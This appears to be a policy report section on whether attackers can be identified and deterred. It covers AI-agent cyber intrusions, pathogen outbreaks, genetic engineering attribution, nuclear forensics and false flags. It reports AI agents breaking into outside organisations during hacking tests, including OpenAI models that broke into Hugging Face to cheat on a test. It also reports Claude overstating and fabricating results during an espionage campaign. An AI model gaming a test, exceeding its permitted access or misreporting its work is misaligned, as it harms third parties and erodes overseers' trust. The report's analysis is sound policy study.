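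Bund, Bendiek and Hemmelskamp found in *2024 Cyber Activity Balance* that the average time between a first compromise and a public attribution has fallen continuously since 2020. They credit part of the drop to closer cooperation between companies and governments, but caution that activists and extortionists who boast about their attacks also pull the average down. Governments can be far slower. Estonia took until September 2024 to blame a unit of Russian military intelligence for breaking into three of its ministries in November 2020. It was the first time Estonia had officially attributed a cyber operation to a foreign state.

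Quiet intrusions also take longer to come to light. In EuRepoC's *2023 Cyber Activity Balance* (2024), operations recorded in 2023 had begun, on average, about six months before anyone disclosed them. The delay was typically two to three months for disruption and ransomware. It was 7.7 months for data theft and 12.8 months for intrusions in which the attackers gained control of a system and then did nothing visible with it. The last group includes the preparations a patient rival might make before a larger attack.

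Companies make most attributions of cyber intrusions. The Internet Governance Project counted 98 attributions, of which private actors alone made 69, governments alone made 18, and the two together made 11. A company can also discover an intrusion that a government later attributes, as happened with the breach of American government agencies through the software supplier SolarWinds, which came to light in 2020. Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Intelligence* recounts that the security company Mandiant discovered the breach, wasn't fully sure who was behind it, and published its findings under a placeholder name for the attacker. The US government attributed the breach in April 2021.

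When governments do name an attacker, they rarely say how sure they are. *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations* (Paulus, 2023) compared 164 official attributions by the United States, Germany, Australia and Japan, 109 of them American. Only some mentioned evidence, and only a few gave a level of confidence. *Strategic Publicity*, a thesis on American attributions to other states between 2010 and 2020, found that they came through separate technical, criminal and political channels rather than a single policy process. An attacker would learn little from these statements about how good American forensics are, yet the model of Baliga and colleagues assumes that the attacker knows this.

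### What the count leaves out

A case enters these statistics only if a victim noticed it, somebody investigated it and somebody made it public. Rid and Buchanan point out that a company or agency that sees no obvious damage may decide not to look for the culprit. Bendiek and colleagues think that missing disclosures and attributions hide much of China's activity, since Chinese groups prefer quiet espionage. Of the 34 operations that investigators attributed to China in 2025, only four were against EU members. It could be that China showed restraint or that Europeans missed other operations, and the database can't be used to tell which.

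The missing cases matter for deterrence because the skilled attacker is both harder to notice and harder to identify. Suppose that half of 1,000 attacks are the work of careless attackers and half the work of careful ones. The victim detects 90 per cent of the careless attacks and finds the culprit in 90 per cent of those it detects. For the careful ones, both figures are 30 per cent. (The numbers are invented.)

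| Attackers | Attacks | Detected | Culprit identified | Success rate among detected attacks | Attacker's risk of being identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 500 | 450 | 405 | 90% | 81% |
| Careful | 500 | 150 | 45 | 30% | 9% |
| All | 1,000 | 600 | 450 | 75% | 45% |

The victim identifies the attacker in three cases out of four, but a careful attacker has only a 9 per cent chance of being identified. The first section assumed a punishment of 10, a prize worth 4 and a 0.9 chance that the victim strikes back once it knows the culprit. With those figures, a careless attacker expects to lose 7.29, more than the prize, and is deterred, while a careful one expects to lose 0.81 and attacks. Any superintelligence capable enough to be a serious threat would presumably belong in the second row, so an average taken over criminals, activists and spies tells us little about the risk it would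 run.

Some published attributions may be wrong. They are seldom tested, because foreign intelligence officers rarely stand trial and governments rarely confess. Later evidence sometimes changes the answer. The group NoName057(16) has claimed attacks on European websites since 2022, and most observers thought it was a band of pro-Russian volunteers. In December 2025, more than three years after the group appeared, the United States and its partners said publicly that an organisation established on behalf of the Kremlin had set it up and helped choose its targets.

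Two intruders may also be in the same system at once. In September 2025, a breach at the aviation supplier Collins Aerospace disrupted at least seven major European airports. A criminal group admitted to breaking in and stealing data but denied planting the ransomware that caused the disruption. Reporting by British and EU cyber agencies suggests that the group may have been telling the truth and that another intruder was in the system too.

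### When there is nobody at the keyboard

Most of the clues that Rid and Buchanan describe are about people, and it isn't obvious how many of them remain when an agent does the work. The last column of this table is inferred from what agents can do, and only a handful of real cases support it so far.

| Clue | What it revealed about human hackers | What an agent changes |
|---|---|---|
| Working hours | A lunch break in Shanghai | An agent needs no sleep, though the people supervising it do |
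| Language | Spanish slang in the Careto spyware | A model can write in many languages, but its instructions may be in its operator's own |
| Reused code and servers | A link between Stuxnet and Duqu | An agent can write new tools cheaply, and many unconnected attackers may use the same agent software |
| Personal accounts | The man with the photo albums | No person need appear in the traffic, though somebody may hold an account with the company that supplies the model |
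| Mistakes | A real email address or location | Agents make mistakes too, and they may leave long logs of everything they tried |

Companies that supply AI models are a new source of evidence for tracing intrusions. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, noticed that somebody was using its programming tool, Claude Code, to attack about thirty organisations. It estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in at a few decisions. In its November report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, Anthropic attributed the attacks with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002.

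This did not require any victim to notice anything, because Anthropic could see its own customers' requests. But other researchers could not check the result. Security researcher Kevin Beaumont and others objected that the report contained no indicators of compromise, the server addresses and file signatures that let other defenders look for the same intruder. The report also did not explain how Anthropic had linked a set of accounts to the Chinese state. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold this information, and the attribution may be right. But outsiders have to trust Anthropic on that link, which is the most important step, and the company has a commercial interest in showing that its models are powerful and its monitoring works.

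Anthropic reported that Claude often overstated its results during the campaign and sometimes made them up, for instance by claiming to have obtained credentials that did not work. Investigators can use an agent's logged account of what it did as evidence, but they need to check it against the victim's own systems.

### Hugging Face, July 2026

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). It had fixed the vulnerability, brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the case to the police, but it did not know who was responsible. Five days later OpenAI said that its own models had done it during an internal test of their hacking ability. Because OpenAI came forward, this is one of the few cases in which anyone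 can compare what the victim could work out with what actually happened.

Hugging Face was well equipped to investigate. It had caught the intrusion with the help of language models that sift through security alerts, and it then used AI agents to analyse the attacker's log of more than 17,000 events. Within hours, instead of the usual days, the agents worked out the order of events, identified which credentials the intruder had touched, and separated real damage from decoy activity. The safety filters on leading commercial models blocked these requests, because attack commands look much the same whether an attacker or an investigator submits them. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, on its own machines.

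A longer reconstruction followed in late July. According to a passage reproduced in skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, it covered about 17,600 actions, which Hugging Face sorted into some 6,280 clusters running from the early hours of 9 July to the afternoon of 13 July. The investigators recovered these actions from logs that the agent left on an outside service for running code. In Rid and Buchanan's terms, Hugging Face could answer in remarkable detail how the attack was carried out, but could not tell from that detail who was responsible.

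Hugging Face said on 16 July that it didn't know which model had powered the agents, but that it might have been a commercial model that somebody had tricked into misbehaving or an openly available one without restrictions. It did not say that it suspected a leading AI laboratory or mention that a laboratory's own test might have gone wrong. It noticed that the agents appeared to run on software made for security research, which in hindsight was a good clue. The attacker's skill might have pointed to a few laboratories, as Stuxnet's sophistication had pointed to a few governments, but only if Hugging Face could have been sure that no publicly available model was good enough. On 20 July, the day before the admission, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still described the attack as the work of an unidentified agent system.

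Meanwhile, OpenAI was investigating what it thought was a separate problem. The dates below come from OpenAI's August technical report and from *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack against Hugging Face* (Willison, 2026), which summarises a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference.

| Date in 2026 | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | | Staff trace a security alert to a hacking test and advise that there is no need to stop it |
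| 5 July | | A second alert leads staff to a compromised internal system, which they take offline |
| 7 July | | Hacking tests resume |
| 9–13 July | Agents attack | Nobody notices |
| Week of 13 July | Detects the intrusion | |
| 16 July | Discloses it, culprit unknown | Contacts Hugging Face to ask whether it has been affected |
| 19 July | | Detects suspicious activity on its own network and starts revoking credentials |
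| 20 July | Tells OpenAI that it has already revoked the credentials | Realises that its agents were the attackers |
| 21 July | | Says so publicly |

The entry for 20 July records the attribution. OpenAI had found Hugging Face credentials during its own investigation and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already revoked them because the intruder had used them. From this exchange, the two companies discovered that they had been investigating the same incident from opposite ends.

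Someone would probably have connected OpenAI's detailed records with Hugging Face's public disclosure anyway, but it might have taken a while. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that OpenAI's public statement described a materially different route into Hugging Face's systems from the one Hugging Face had described. A reader with only the two statements, and no credentials to match up, could reasonably have wondered whether they were about the same attack.

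Motive would have been a poor guide to who broke into Hugging Face, because an investigator who began by listing people with something to gain would have thought of criminals, competitors and spies. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's later conclusion that the agent had been trying to cheat on a test. It had guessed that Hugging Face stored the answers, and it broke in to get them.

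OpenAI found several things in its own records that an outside investigation probably would not have found. According to its report, an unreleased research model carried out most of the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI could also identify other organisations whose exposed credentials the agents had used. On 26 May, in an unrelated training run, agents had used the exposed credentials of Hugging Face users to set up a repository on the platform. OpenAI has found no evidence connecting this to the July attack, and Hugging Face's disclosure of 16 July does not mention it.

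All this is OpenAI's account of its own failure, although it hired CrowdStrike to check the main findings and asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the agents' behaviour. There is little reason to doubt its admission of the break-in, since companies don't usually claim break-ins they didn't commit, but the admission is weaker evidence that nothing else happened.

### The other test failures, and Taiwan

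Hugging Face was one of several organisations attacked by models that were supposed to be taking a test. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured hacking evaluations. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that the evaluations went back to April, so up to four months passed between the earliest of them and the disclosure. Again, the public learned who was responsible from the company that ran the models.

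No operator came forward after AI agents attacked Taiwan's government in July. According to the Taipei Times (2026), the agents launched twelve waves of attacks over four days, and the Israeli company Dream Security was the first to detect them. SC Media's *Taiwan confirms AI assisted cyberattack on government systems* reports that the attacker mapped 21 connected systems, broke into 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records.

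Investigators again had the attacker's own records. Security Buzz's *AI Agents Autonomously Breached Taiwan Government Networks in Four Days* traces the discovery of the operation to a 160-megabyte archive of the agents' logs. Communications in the operation's files were in simplified Chinese, which is used in mainland China but generally not in Taiwan. The Taipei Times reports that the researchers thought a connection with China was likely for this reason.

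The attacker was probably China, but the public evidence is thin. Simplified Chinese text is a weak clue because it is also standard in Singapore and anyone can produce it with a language model. Rid and Buchanan warned about language clues long before such models existed. Much of the confidence in blaming China must come from its record. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that Taiwan's National Security Bureau counted an average of 2.63 million Chinese cyberattacks a day in 2025. That record also makes China an obvious country for another attacker to imitate.

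Taiwan's digital ministry was more careful than the press and spoke of an "overseas source". Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* reports that the ministry said it had determined where the attacks came from but did not disclose the origin. Outsiders can't tell whether the ministry was unsure, was protecting its methods, or wanted to avoid a quarrel, and the attacker may not be able to tell either. Deterrence doesn't strictly require a public announcement, since a government can retaliate quietly against a culprit it has never named, but then nobody else learns that attackers get caught.

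Accounts differ on how much people were involved in the attack. Dream's findings led to reports that it was fully autonomous. The ministry described both manual work and AI agents, and SC Media found many security professionals unwilling to call the attack fully autonomous. This matters to investigators because anyone who took part may have worked regular hours, held an account somewhere or made a mistake that can be traced to an employer.

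| Incident | When it happened | When the public learned of it | Who identified the culprit | Delay before the culprit was public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Detected mid-September 2025 | November 2025 | Anthropic, which supplied the model | About two months after detection |
| Anthropic's test breaches | From April 2026 | 30 July 2026 | Anthropic, which ran the models | Up to four months |
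| Hugging Face | 9–13 July 2026 | 16 July 2026 | OpenAI, which ran the models | Eight days after the attack ended |
| Taiwan | July 2026 | August 2026 | Researchers suspected China | No official name |

### Whose records settle the matter?

In every case in this table where someone confidently named a culprit, the evidence came from the company that ran or supplied the model. In the game theory models, by contrast, the victim studies a signal and draws its own conclusions. Hugging Face studied its signal about as well as anyone could have, but the evidence identifying the culprit was in OpenAI's files.

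The disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic are poor evidence that deliberate attacks would be traced, because both companies were reporting accidents, which they had legal and commercial reasons to disclose and no strategic reason to hide. A state that had ordered the attack on Hugging Face would have said nothing, and the victim would have had a record of 17,600 actions without knowing who was responsible. A supplier can sometimes identify the attacker, as Anthropic did with GTG-1002, but only when the attacker rents its model. A government with its own superintelligence, or a superintelligence with its own hardware, has no supplier to report it.

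Logs are also useful only if they exist and nobody has altered them. An operator that keeps complete logs can disprove a false accusation, but the same logs would be evidence against it if it were guilty, so an operator planning an attack would prefer not to keep them. A later section discusses whether governments can require all operators to keep and share logs.

### An attacker that doesn't know it attacked

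The Hugging Face case also contradicts this report's assumption that an attacker knows what it has done, because between 13 and 20 July OpenAI did not know that its systems had broken into Hugging Face. If a government had asked on the 18th, OpenAI would have sincerely denied it. Intercepting its executives' phone calls, the kind of intelligence that Rid and Buchanan value most, would have revealed only that they thought they might be among the victims.

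Investigators therefore have to consider that nobody may have ordered an attack, even when the machine and the model behind it are beyond dispute. The clues inside OpenAI did not help at the time, either. Staff correctly traced the June alert to a hacking test, and so had identified the right system two weeks before it attacked anybody, but they decided that the test could continue.

A threat of punishment works differently when an AI agent attacks without orders, because its operator never weighed the gain from attacking against the risk. Punishing the operator can still do some good, since operators who are punished for accidents will take more care to prevent them, as in other dangerous industries. But a party that has chosen not to attack may then suffer retaliation for what its systems did without orders. That possibility should be counted in f, the risk run by those who decide not to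 attack.

Better forensics could increase the risk of punishing an accident as an attack, and would not remove it. If victims could trace every intrusion to the system responsible but could not tell whether it was ordered or accidental, deliberate attackers would face a higher risk of punishment, but so would every operator whose agents might escape from a test. How much deterrence remains would depend on how often accidents happen and how harshly victims punish them. In the summer of 2026, two of the leading AI developers each discovered that they had attacked outsiders by accident. The victims and operators were all companies that could settle things by telephone. Four days passed between Hugging Face's disclosure of the intrusion and OpenAI's discovery that it was responsible. Rival governments might face a similar gap, in which neither side knew the truth and one of them had to decide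 what to do.

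## Could the maker of an engineered pathogen be identified?

An epidemic, unlike the intrusion at Hugging Face, can have a natural cause. Before a government can punish someone for an outbreak, it has to establish whether the outbreak was natural, accidental or deliberate, whether anyone engineered the organism, who made or supplied it, and who released it.

Answering one of these questions often leaves the others open. A laboratory can leak a virus that its staff collected from a bat and never altered. An attacker can use an ordinary organism, and a thief can release what somebody else made. Biologists have built software that predicts who engineered a piece of DNA, and it has become fairly accurate on test data. But nobody has yet proved that an engineered pathogen caused an outbreak, so the evidence on attribution comes from investigations of ordinary organisms, databases of research DNA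 and a comparison with nuclear weapons.

### Four outbreaks

In September and October 1984, 751 people in The Dalles, a small town in Oregon, fell ill with salmonella after eating at local restaurants. Health officials blamed poor hygiene among food handlers. Some residents suspected the followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh, who had a commune nearby and wanted to win a county election, but they had no proof. A year later the guru accused his former lieutenants. Police found a matching strain in the commune's laboratory, and two of its leaders pleaded guilty in 1986. The evidence was by then very strong, but investigators had access to the patients, the restaurants and the organism from the start, and they did not recognize the outbreak as an attack until the guru made his accusation.

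The Soviet government hid the source of an anthrax outbreak that killed more than 60 people in the city of Sverdlovsk in April 1979. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected an accident at a military laboratory there but couldn't inspect it, and some respected American scientists found the meat story plausible. Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the military's responsibility in 1992. In 1994 a team led by the biologist Matthew Meselson published a map of the victims' movements, which showed that most of them had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. The case for an accidental release is now very strong, but establishing it took 13 to 15 years and the collapse of the Soviet Union.

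The anthrax letters of 2001 were clearly an attack. Someone began posting them to news organisations a week after the attacks of 11 September, and later sent others to two US senators. The letters contained Islamist slogans. The National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) counts 22 cases of anthrax between 4 October and 20 November, five of them fatal. The bacteria showed no sign of engineering and belonged to a strain that American laboratories used for research, so the FBI had to find out which laboratory the bacteria came from and who had taken them.

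The FBI's anthrax investigation took seven years and more than 600,000 hours on six continents, according to KUNC's *FBI Faulted For Overstating Science In Anthrax Case* (2011). The FBI focused for a time on the scientist Steven Hatfill, who turned out to be innocent and received a $5.8 million settlement. It also checked more than a thousand samples of the strain for a few rare mutations found in the letters' spores, and traced the spores to a flask kept by Bruce Ivins, an Army scientist. Ivins killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him.

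The FBI asked the National Research Council to review the science the same year. The National Academies announced the main finding under the title *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings*. The mutations were consistent with the flask being the source, but the same mutations might have arisen independently in another culture. Even a perfect match would have identified only the flask, not the person who took spores from it. To identify Ivins as that person, the FBI relied on circumstantial evidence such as his late hours in the laboratory, and no court ever tested that evidence.

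### SARS-CoV-2

The origin of SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, has been in dispute since soon after the first known cases in December 2019. In June 2025, after 52 meetings, the World Health Organization's advisory group on the question reported that the weight of the available evidence suggests the virus passed to people from bats, either directly or through another animal (WHO, 2025). CIDRAP's *WHO adds XFG to SARS-CoV-2 variants under monitoring* notes that the group could not rule out a laboratory accident. China had not given the group hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, details of the animals sold in Wuhan's markets, or information about work and safety conditions in the city's laboratories. In a Nature article excerpted in the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *COVID's origins*, 23 of the group's 27 original members wrote that without more data nobody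 can be certain when, where or how the virus reached people.

American intelligence agencies disagree about the origin of COVID-19. U.S. Right to Know's *Newly released U.S. intelligence memo reveals plans for independent COVID origins study* describes a National Intelligence Council memo of 17 January 2025, which the group obtained through a lawsuit. According to the memo, the CIA, the FBI and the Department of Energy favour a research-related incident, while four other agencies and the Council favour a natural origin.

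Few of the agencies are very sure. A CIA spokesperson quoted by CBS News said the agency had low confidence in its view and still considered both explanations plausible. Hart's *The Lab-Leak Memos*, a newsletter article that argues for the laboratory explanation, gives the Department of Energy's confidence as low and the FBI's as moderate. When the agencies first published their views in 2021, those that favoured a natural origin also had low confidence.

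There is more agreement about whether the virus was engineered. Al Jazeera's *البيت الأبيض يكشف خيوطا جديدة عن انتشار فيروس كورونا* reports that in an assessment declassified in 2023, nearly all the agencies judged that it was not, and all of them rejected the idea that it was a weapon. Holmes, Rambaut and colleagues (2025) note in *COVID conspiracy theories are making it harder to prevent the next pandemic* that SAGO also found no scientific evidence of deliberate manipulation. They are parties to the dispute, having argued for a natural origin in an influential 2020 paper. None of this excludes a laboratory accident, because a researcher could have caught an unaltered virus while collecting or studying it.

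American officials have sounded far more certain in public. The White House has adopted the laboratory explanation, and in June 2026 the Director of National Intelligence published documents under the title *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID*. That same month, her office released the divided memo with parts blacked out, partly to protect intelligence sources and methods (ODNI, 2026). The dispute continued in November, when the director of the National Institutes of Health asked for an investigation into who had written the 2020 paper, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration renews its attack on Anthony Fauci with a discredited claim* (2026). A foreign government trying to estimate how much evidence the United States needs before it blames someone would draw different conclusions from these public statements than from the memo.

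| Outbreak | Natural, accidental or deliberate? | Engineered? | Source of the organism | Who released it? | Time to the best answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon, 1984 | Deliberate, though officials first blamed poor hygiene | No | The commune's laboratory | Two leaders pleaded guilty | One to two years |
| Sverdlovsk, 1979 | Accidental, though officials blamed meat | No sign of it | A military laboratory | The laboratory's staff, by accident | 13 to 15 years |
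| Anthrax letters, 2001 | Deliberate | No | Probably one Army flask | The FBI named Ivins, who never stood trial | About seven years |
| SARS-CoV-2, 2019 | Natural or accidental, in dispute | Nearly all US agencies think not | Unknown | Unknown, if anybody did | Still open in December 2026 |

Investigators could not settle any of these cases from the organism alone. They needed an accusation from inside the commune in Oregon and a map of the wind in Sverdlovsk, and they are still waiting for records from Wuhan. In the cyber cases, too, the decisive evidence was in somebody else's files. Software that recognises who engineered an organism would have been of little use, because probably none of the four organisms was engineered.

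### Recognising an engineer by habit

The software works because genetic engineers can usually reach the same result in several ways. Their choices depend on their training, experience, habits and resources. *The biosecurity benefits of genetic engineering attribution* (Lewis et al., 2020) calls the sum of these choices a "methodological signature". Genetic engineering attribution means inferring the designer from that signature. *Deep learning to predict the lab-of-origin of engineered DNA* (Nielsen and Voigt, 2018) found that often no single choice identifies the laboratory, since each may be common on its own, but the combination does.

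To learn such combinations, a model needs many examples with the maker's name attached. Most of the research uses Addgene, a repository where laboratories deposit plasmids, small rings of DNA that biologists use to carry genes into cells. Nielsen and Voigt trained a neural network on 42,364 sequences from 2,230 laboratories. Its first guess was right 48 per cent of the time.

*A machine learning toolkit for genetic engineering attribution to facilitate biosecurity* (Alley, Turpin and colleagues, 2020) used data on 81,834 plasmids from 3,751 laboratories. The researchers pooled the many laboratories that had deposited fewer than ten plasmids into one category called "Unknown Engineered", which left 1,314 categories for the model to choose from. They also excluded from the test any plasmid descended from one in the training data, because the model could otherwise have scored well by recognising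 near copies.

A compression algorithm first found 1,000 recurring fragments of DNA and rewrote every plasmid as a string of those fragments. A recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence piece by piece, then took 100 random stretches of each plasmid along with six facts about it, such as its host's growth temperature. Averaging its predictions over the stretches gave a probability for every laboratory. The top-ranked laboratory was the correct one for 70.1 per cent of the plasmids in the test, and the correct laboratory was among the top ten for 84.7 per cent.

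Crook, Warmbrod and colleagues (2022) report in *Analysis of the first genetic engineering attribution challenge* that 299 teams submitted predictions to a 2020 public competition using the same data, and that the winner's first guess was right 81.9 per cent of the time. Averaging the four prizewinning models raised this to 83.1 per cent. One of the four used no neural networks and took less than an hour on an ordinary processor, while comparable entries took more than 40 hours on graphics chips.

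Two other methods appeared in 2021. *PlasmidHawk improves lab of origin prediction of engineered plasmids using sequence alignment* (Wang, Kille and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that compares sequences directly and can show which stretches link a plasmid to a laboratory. *Deep metric learning improves lab of origin prediction of engineered plasmids* (Camargo, Soares and colleagues, 2021) describes a network trained to rank laboratories by how closely a plasmid resembles their work.

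| Method | First guess right | True laboratory among the first ten |
|---|---|---|
| Nielsen and Voigt, on a smaller dataset | 48% | 70% |
| Alley and colleagues | 70.1% | 84.7% |
| Wang and colleagues | 76% | 85% |
| Camargo and colleagues | – | 90% |
| Competition winner | 81.9% | 94.9% |
| Average of the four prizewinners | 83.1% | 95.1% |

These are impressive scores for a choice among 1,314 categories, but a victim also has to know how far to trust a particular guess. In the model of Baliga and colleagues, the victim strikes back only if the probability of guilt exceeds a threshold, so guesses given a probability of 0.9 need to be right nine times in ten. Alley and colleagues found that their model's stated confidence was off by 4.7 percentage points on average, and by 1.6 after a simple correction. Three of the four prizewinners in the competition were off by an average of 23.5 points.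 This may be easy to fix, because the organisers rewarded teams only for ranking the true laboratory in the first ten. Until it is fixed, a government that adopts one of these more accurate models will have a better list of suspects but less reliable probabilities for deciding whether to retaliate.

The list can also clear people. Crook and colleagues asked how long it must be to include the true laboratory 99 per cent of the time. Earlier models needed at least 898 names, and the average of the prizewinners needed 177. A list of 177 clears the other 1,137 of the 1,314 categories, which lowers f, the first section's term for the risk run by the innocent. To include the true laboratory 95 per cent of the time, the winner needed only 11 names.

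Governments retaliate against countries rather than laboratories, so Alley and colleagues also tried to predict a plasmid's country of origin. A simpler model distinguished American plasmids from foreign ones with 84 per cent accuracy. For the foreign plasmids, it identified the correct country out of 33 in 75.8 per cent of cases, and the correct country was among its top three predictions in 87.7 per cent. Always naming the three most common countries would have scored 47 per cent on the top-three measure. The model tended to do worse on countries that had deposited few plasmids, and a secret weapons programme would not deposit any.

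### Makers who are not in the database

A model that chooses among known laboratories can't identify one that is missing from its database. Suppose the model always picks a laboratory and is right 83 per cent of the time when the maker is in the database, but there is an even chance that the maker isn't. Its first guess is then right about 42 per cent of the time, which is too low for a victim whose threshold is one half. The laboratories that worry governments most may not be in the database.

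The "Unknown Engineered" category helps a little. Alley and colleagues designed a new plasmid largely from parts that two known laboratories had made. The model gave that category a probability of about 35 per cent, one of the two laboratories about 3 per cent, and the other 0.3 per cent. When the researchers fed it the plasmid in overlapping pieces, the probability for each laboratory peaked on the parts that laboratory had made. This might show an investigator where a designer got the parts, but it might also lead a hasty investigator to accuse a laboratory that had only shared its work.

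Widely used parts cause a related problem. Alley and colleagues tested the model on a plasmid from 2012 made of very common components, and it assigned a probability of about 25 per cent each to the true laboratory and to another that does similar work. Neither comes near a threshold of 0.75, and each makes the other harder to blame, much as Alpha and Beta did in the second section.

It is also unclear how well results on plasmids carry over to pathogens. An engineer who modifies a virus or bacterium leaves most of its genome unchanged. Alley and colleagues had not tested attribution on such genomes or against deliberate efforts to obscure a design, and they call for both tests. A rival might also imitate another lab's signature, because the signatures are in a shared repository that rivals can study as easily as investigators can. Alley and colleagues advise investigators using tools of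 this accuracy to rely almost entirely on human expertise for now.

All the signatures in these studies come from human designers. If an AI system designed an organism, the design might carry signatures of the model instead. Identifying the model would narrow the search if only one government had it, but hardly at all if thousands of people did. This is speculation, since nobody built the datasets with such designs in mind. A superintelligent investigator might detect much fainter signatures, but it would still need something to compare them with.

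### Nuclear material has fewer possible owners

Nuclear forensics is a similar task with far fewer suspects. The composition of uranium and plutonium depends on the plant or reactor that produced them, so investigators can compare a sample, or the debris of an explosion, with what is known about each producer. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, so evidence that rules out nine suspects in ten would leave about one of them, compared with about 131 of the 1,314 categories in the plasmid data.

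Lieber and Press (2013), in *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, address the fear, which had helped to justify the invasion of Iraq, that a state could arm terrorists anonymously and so destroy an enemy without suffering retaliation. They examined a decade of terrorist incidents to see how often the perpetrators had stayed anonymous. According to the Belfer Center's summary of their study, *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, investigators traced 73 per cent of high-casualty attacks, and 97 per cent of attacks that killed ten or more people in the United States or on the territory of a major ally.

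These percentages concern terrorist groups. Lieber and Press argue that a group can be linked to a state because few countries sponsor terrorism, few groups have more than one sponsor, and only one sponsor, Pakistan, has nuclear weapons or enough material to make them. They conclude that leaders will be as reluctant to give a group a nuclear weapon as to use one themselves.

The short list of sponsors is better evidence for this conclusion than the 97 per cent figure. That figure comes from conventional attacks, for which groups often want credit, but a group secretly acting for a state would have a reason to keep quiet.

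Lieber and Press also doubt that a victim would wait for certainty. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Who's Afraid of Nuclear Terrorism*, they ask whether doubt would stop Israel from retaliating against Iran if Hezbollah bombed Israel and Israel suspected that Iran had supplied the weapons. It probably wouldn't, and Iran has to take that into account. But if Israel would strike Iran whether or not Iran had supplied the weapons, Iran gains less by refusing to supply them. Israel's willingness to retaliate without certainty protects it in this example, but also raises the risk to Iran, whether Iran is guilty or innocent.

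Deliberate transfer isn't the only danger, as the title of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New Study Downplays Threat of “Nuclear Handoff,” But Nuclear Terrorism Threat Remains* (2013) points out. In *Deterring State Sponsorship of Nuclear Terrorism*, Levi considers security breaches as well as authorised transfers, and discusses how to press states to guard their material better. Forensics would trace the material to the same state whether its government had given it away or a thief had stolen it, just as the anthrax mutations led at best to a flask.

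An engineered pathogen would not have a short list of suspects, as a nuclear attack does, because the tools of genetic engineering are spreading. An exception might be a pathogen so sophisticated that only two or three superintelligences could have designed it. There would then be as few suspects as in the nuclear case, provided the victim knew of every system capable of designing it.

### Punishment that arrives years later

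A missile's source can be identified within minutes, while the outbreaks took from one to fifteen years to attribute, and the pandemic's origin is still unresolved. Delay weakens a threat if the attacker expects the punishment to matter less by the time it comes. In the first section's example, an attacker with a prize worth 4 expected to lose 4.86 and held back. Suppose that each year brings a 20 per cent chance that the punishment lapses, because the victim has lost interest or the attacker no longer exists in a form that punishment could hurt. With a one-year delay, the expected loss falls to 3.89, which makes the attack worthwhile. With a seven-year delay, the length of the anthrax investigation, it falls to 1.02.

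Between long-lived states the yearly chance might be only 2 per cent. The expected loss would then still be 4.22 after seven years, enough for the threat to deter. Rival AI systems, which their developers replace every few months, look more like the first case, unless the punishment falls on the state or company behind them.

A victim could retaliate before the investigation is finished. The evidence available in October 2001 included Islamist slogans in the anthrax letters, but the FBI's investigation eventually led to a US Army laboratory. Early retaliation would have punished somebody for the wrong reasons. Rivals who expect such haste also have less reason to refrain from attacking, since they could be punished even if they are innocent.

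Contagion makes the maker harder to identify. Salmonella and anthrax mostly harmed the people they reached directly, so the location of the patients showed roughly where the release had happened. A contagious disease spreads away from its source before anyone notices, and the early samples that might reveal the source may be in the suspect's own territory, as they are in China. The disease may also infect the attacker's own people, so a list of the victims doesn't show whom the attacker meant to hit. A state has reason to fear infecting its own people, and a superintelligence, though it can't fall ill, may share that fear if it depends on people who can.

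If a pathogen harmed many countries, many governments would investigate, and they might disagree about who made it. Seven agencies within the American government split three to four over the origin of SARS-CoV-2. Allied governments deciding whether to retaliate together would have to agree with less shared intelligence than those agencies had, and during an epidemic.

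## Can an attack be made to look like someone else's, or like an accident?

If the FBI was right that Bruce Ivins sent the anthrax letters of 2001, the Islamist slogans in them were a false flag that made his attack look like someone else's. An attacker can also escape blame through covert sabotage, which hides the attack itself by making the damage look like malfunction, error or bad luck. States have used both. The best-known proposal for deterrence between AI powers relies partly on covert sabotage, so it matters whether a threat can work when the victim may not notice it has been carried out.

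### The Winter Olympics of 2018

On 9 February 2018, malware wiped data from computers supporting the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. The attack hit the opening ceremony, taking down the Olympic website and reporters' Wi-Fi and leaving visitors unable to print their tickets. Security companies soon blamed Russia, North Korea, Iran or China. Most had analysed only a few samples uploaded to a public scanning service, and CyberScoop reports that other experts later criticised them for lacking evidence.

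Later that month, researchers at Talos, the security arm of the networking company Cisco, found that the clues contradicted each other.

| Clue in the malware | Whom it pointed to | Why it proved little |
|---|---|---|
| A file name and an unusual way of wiping large files | Lazarus, a North Korean group | Descriptions of both were publicly available |
| 18.5 per cent of the code shared with a password-stealing tool | APT3, a Chinese group | The tool was itself based on a free program |
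| A function for making encryption keys | APT10, another Chinese group | It could have been a slip or a copy |
| Ways of spreading through a network | The makers of NotPetya, malware that Britain blamed on Russia | Unused pieces of code looked like bait |

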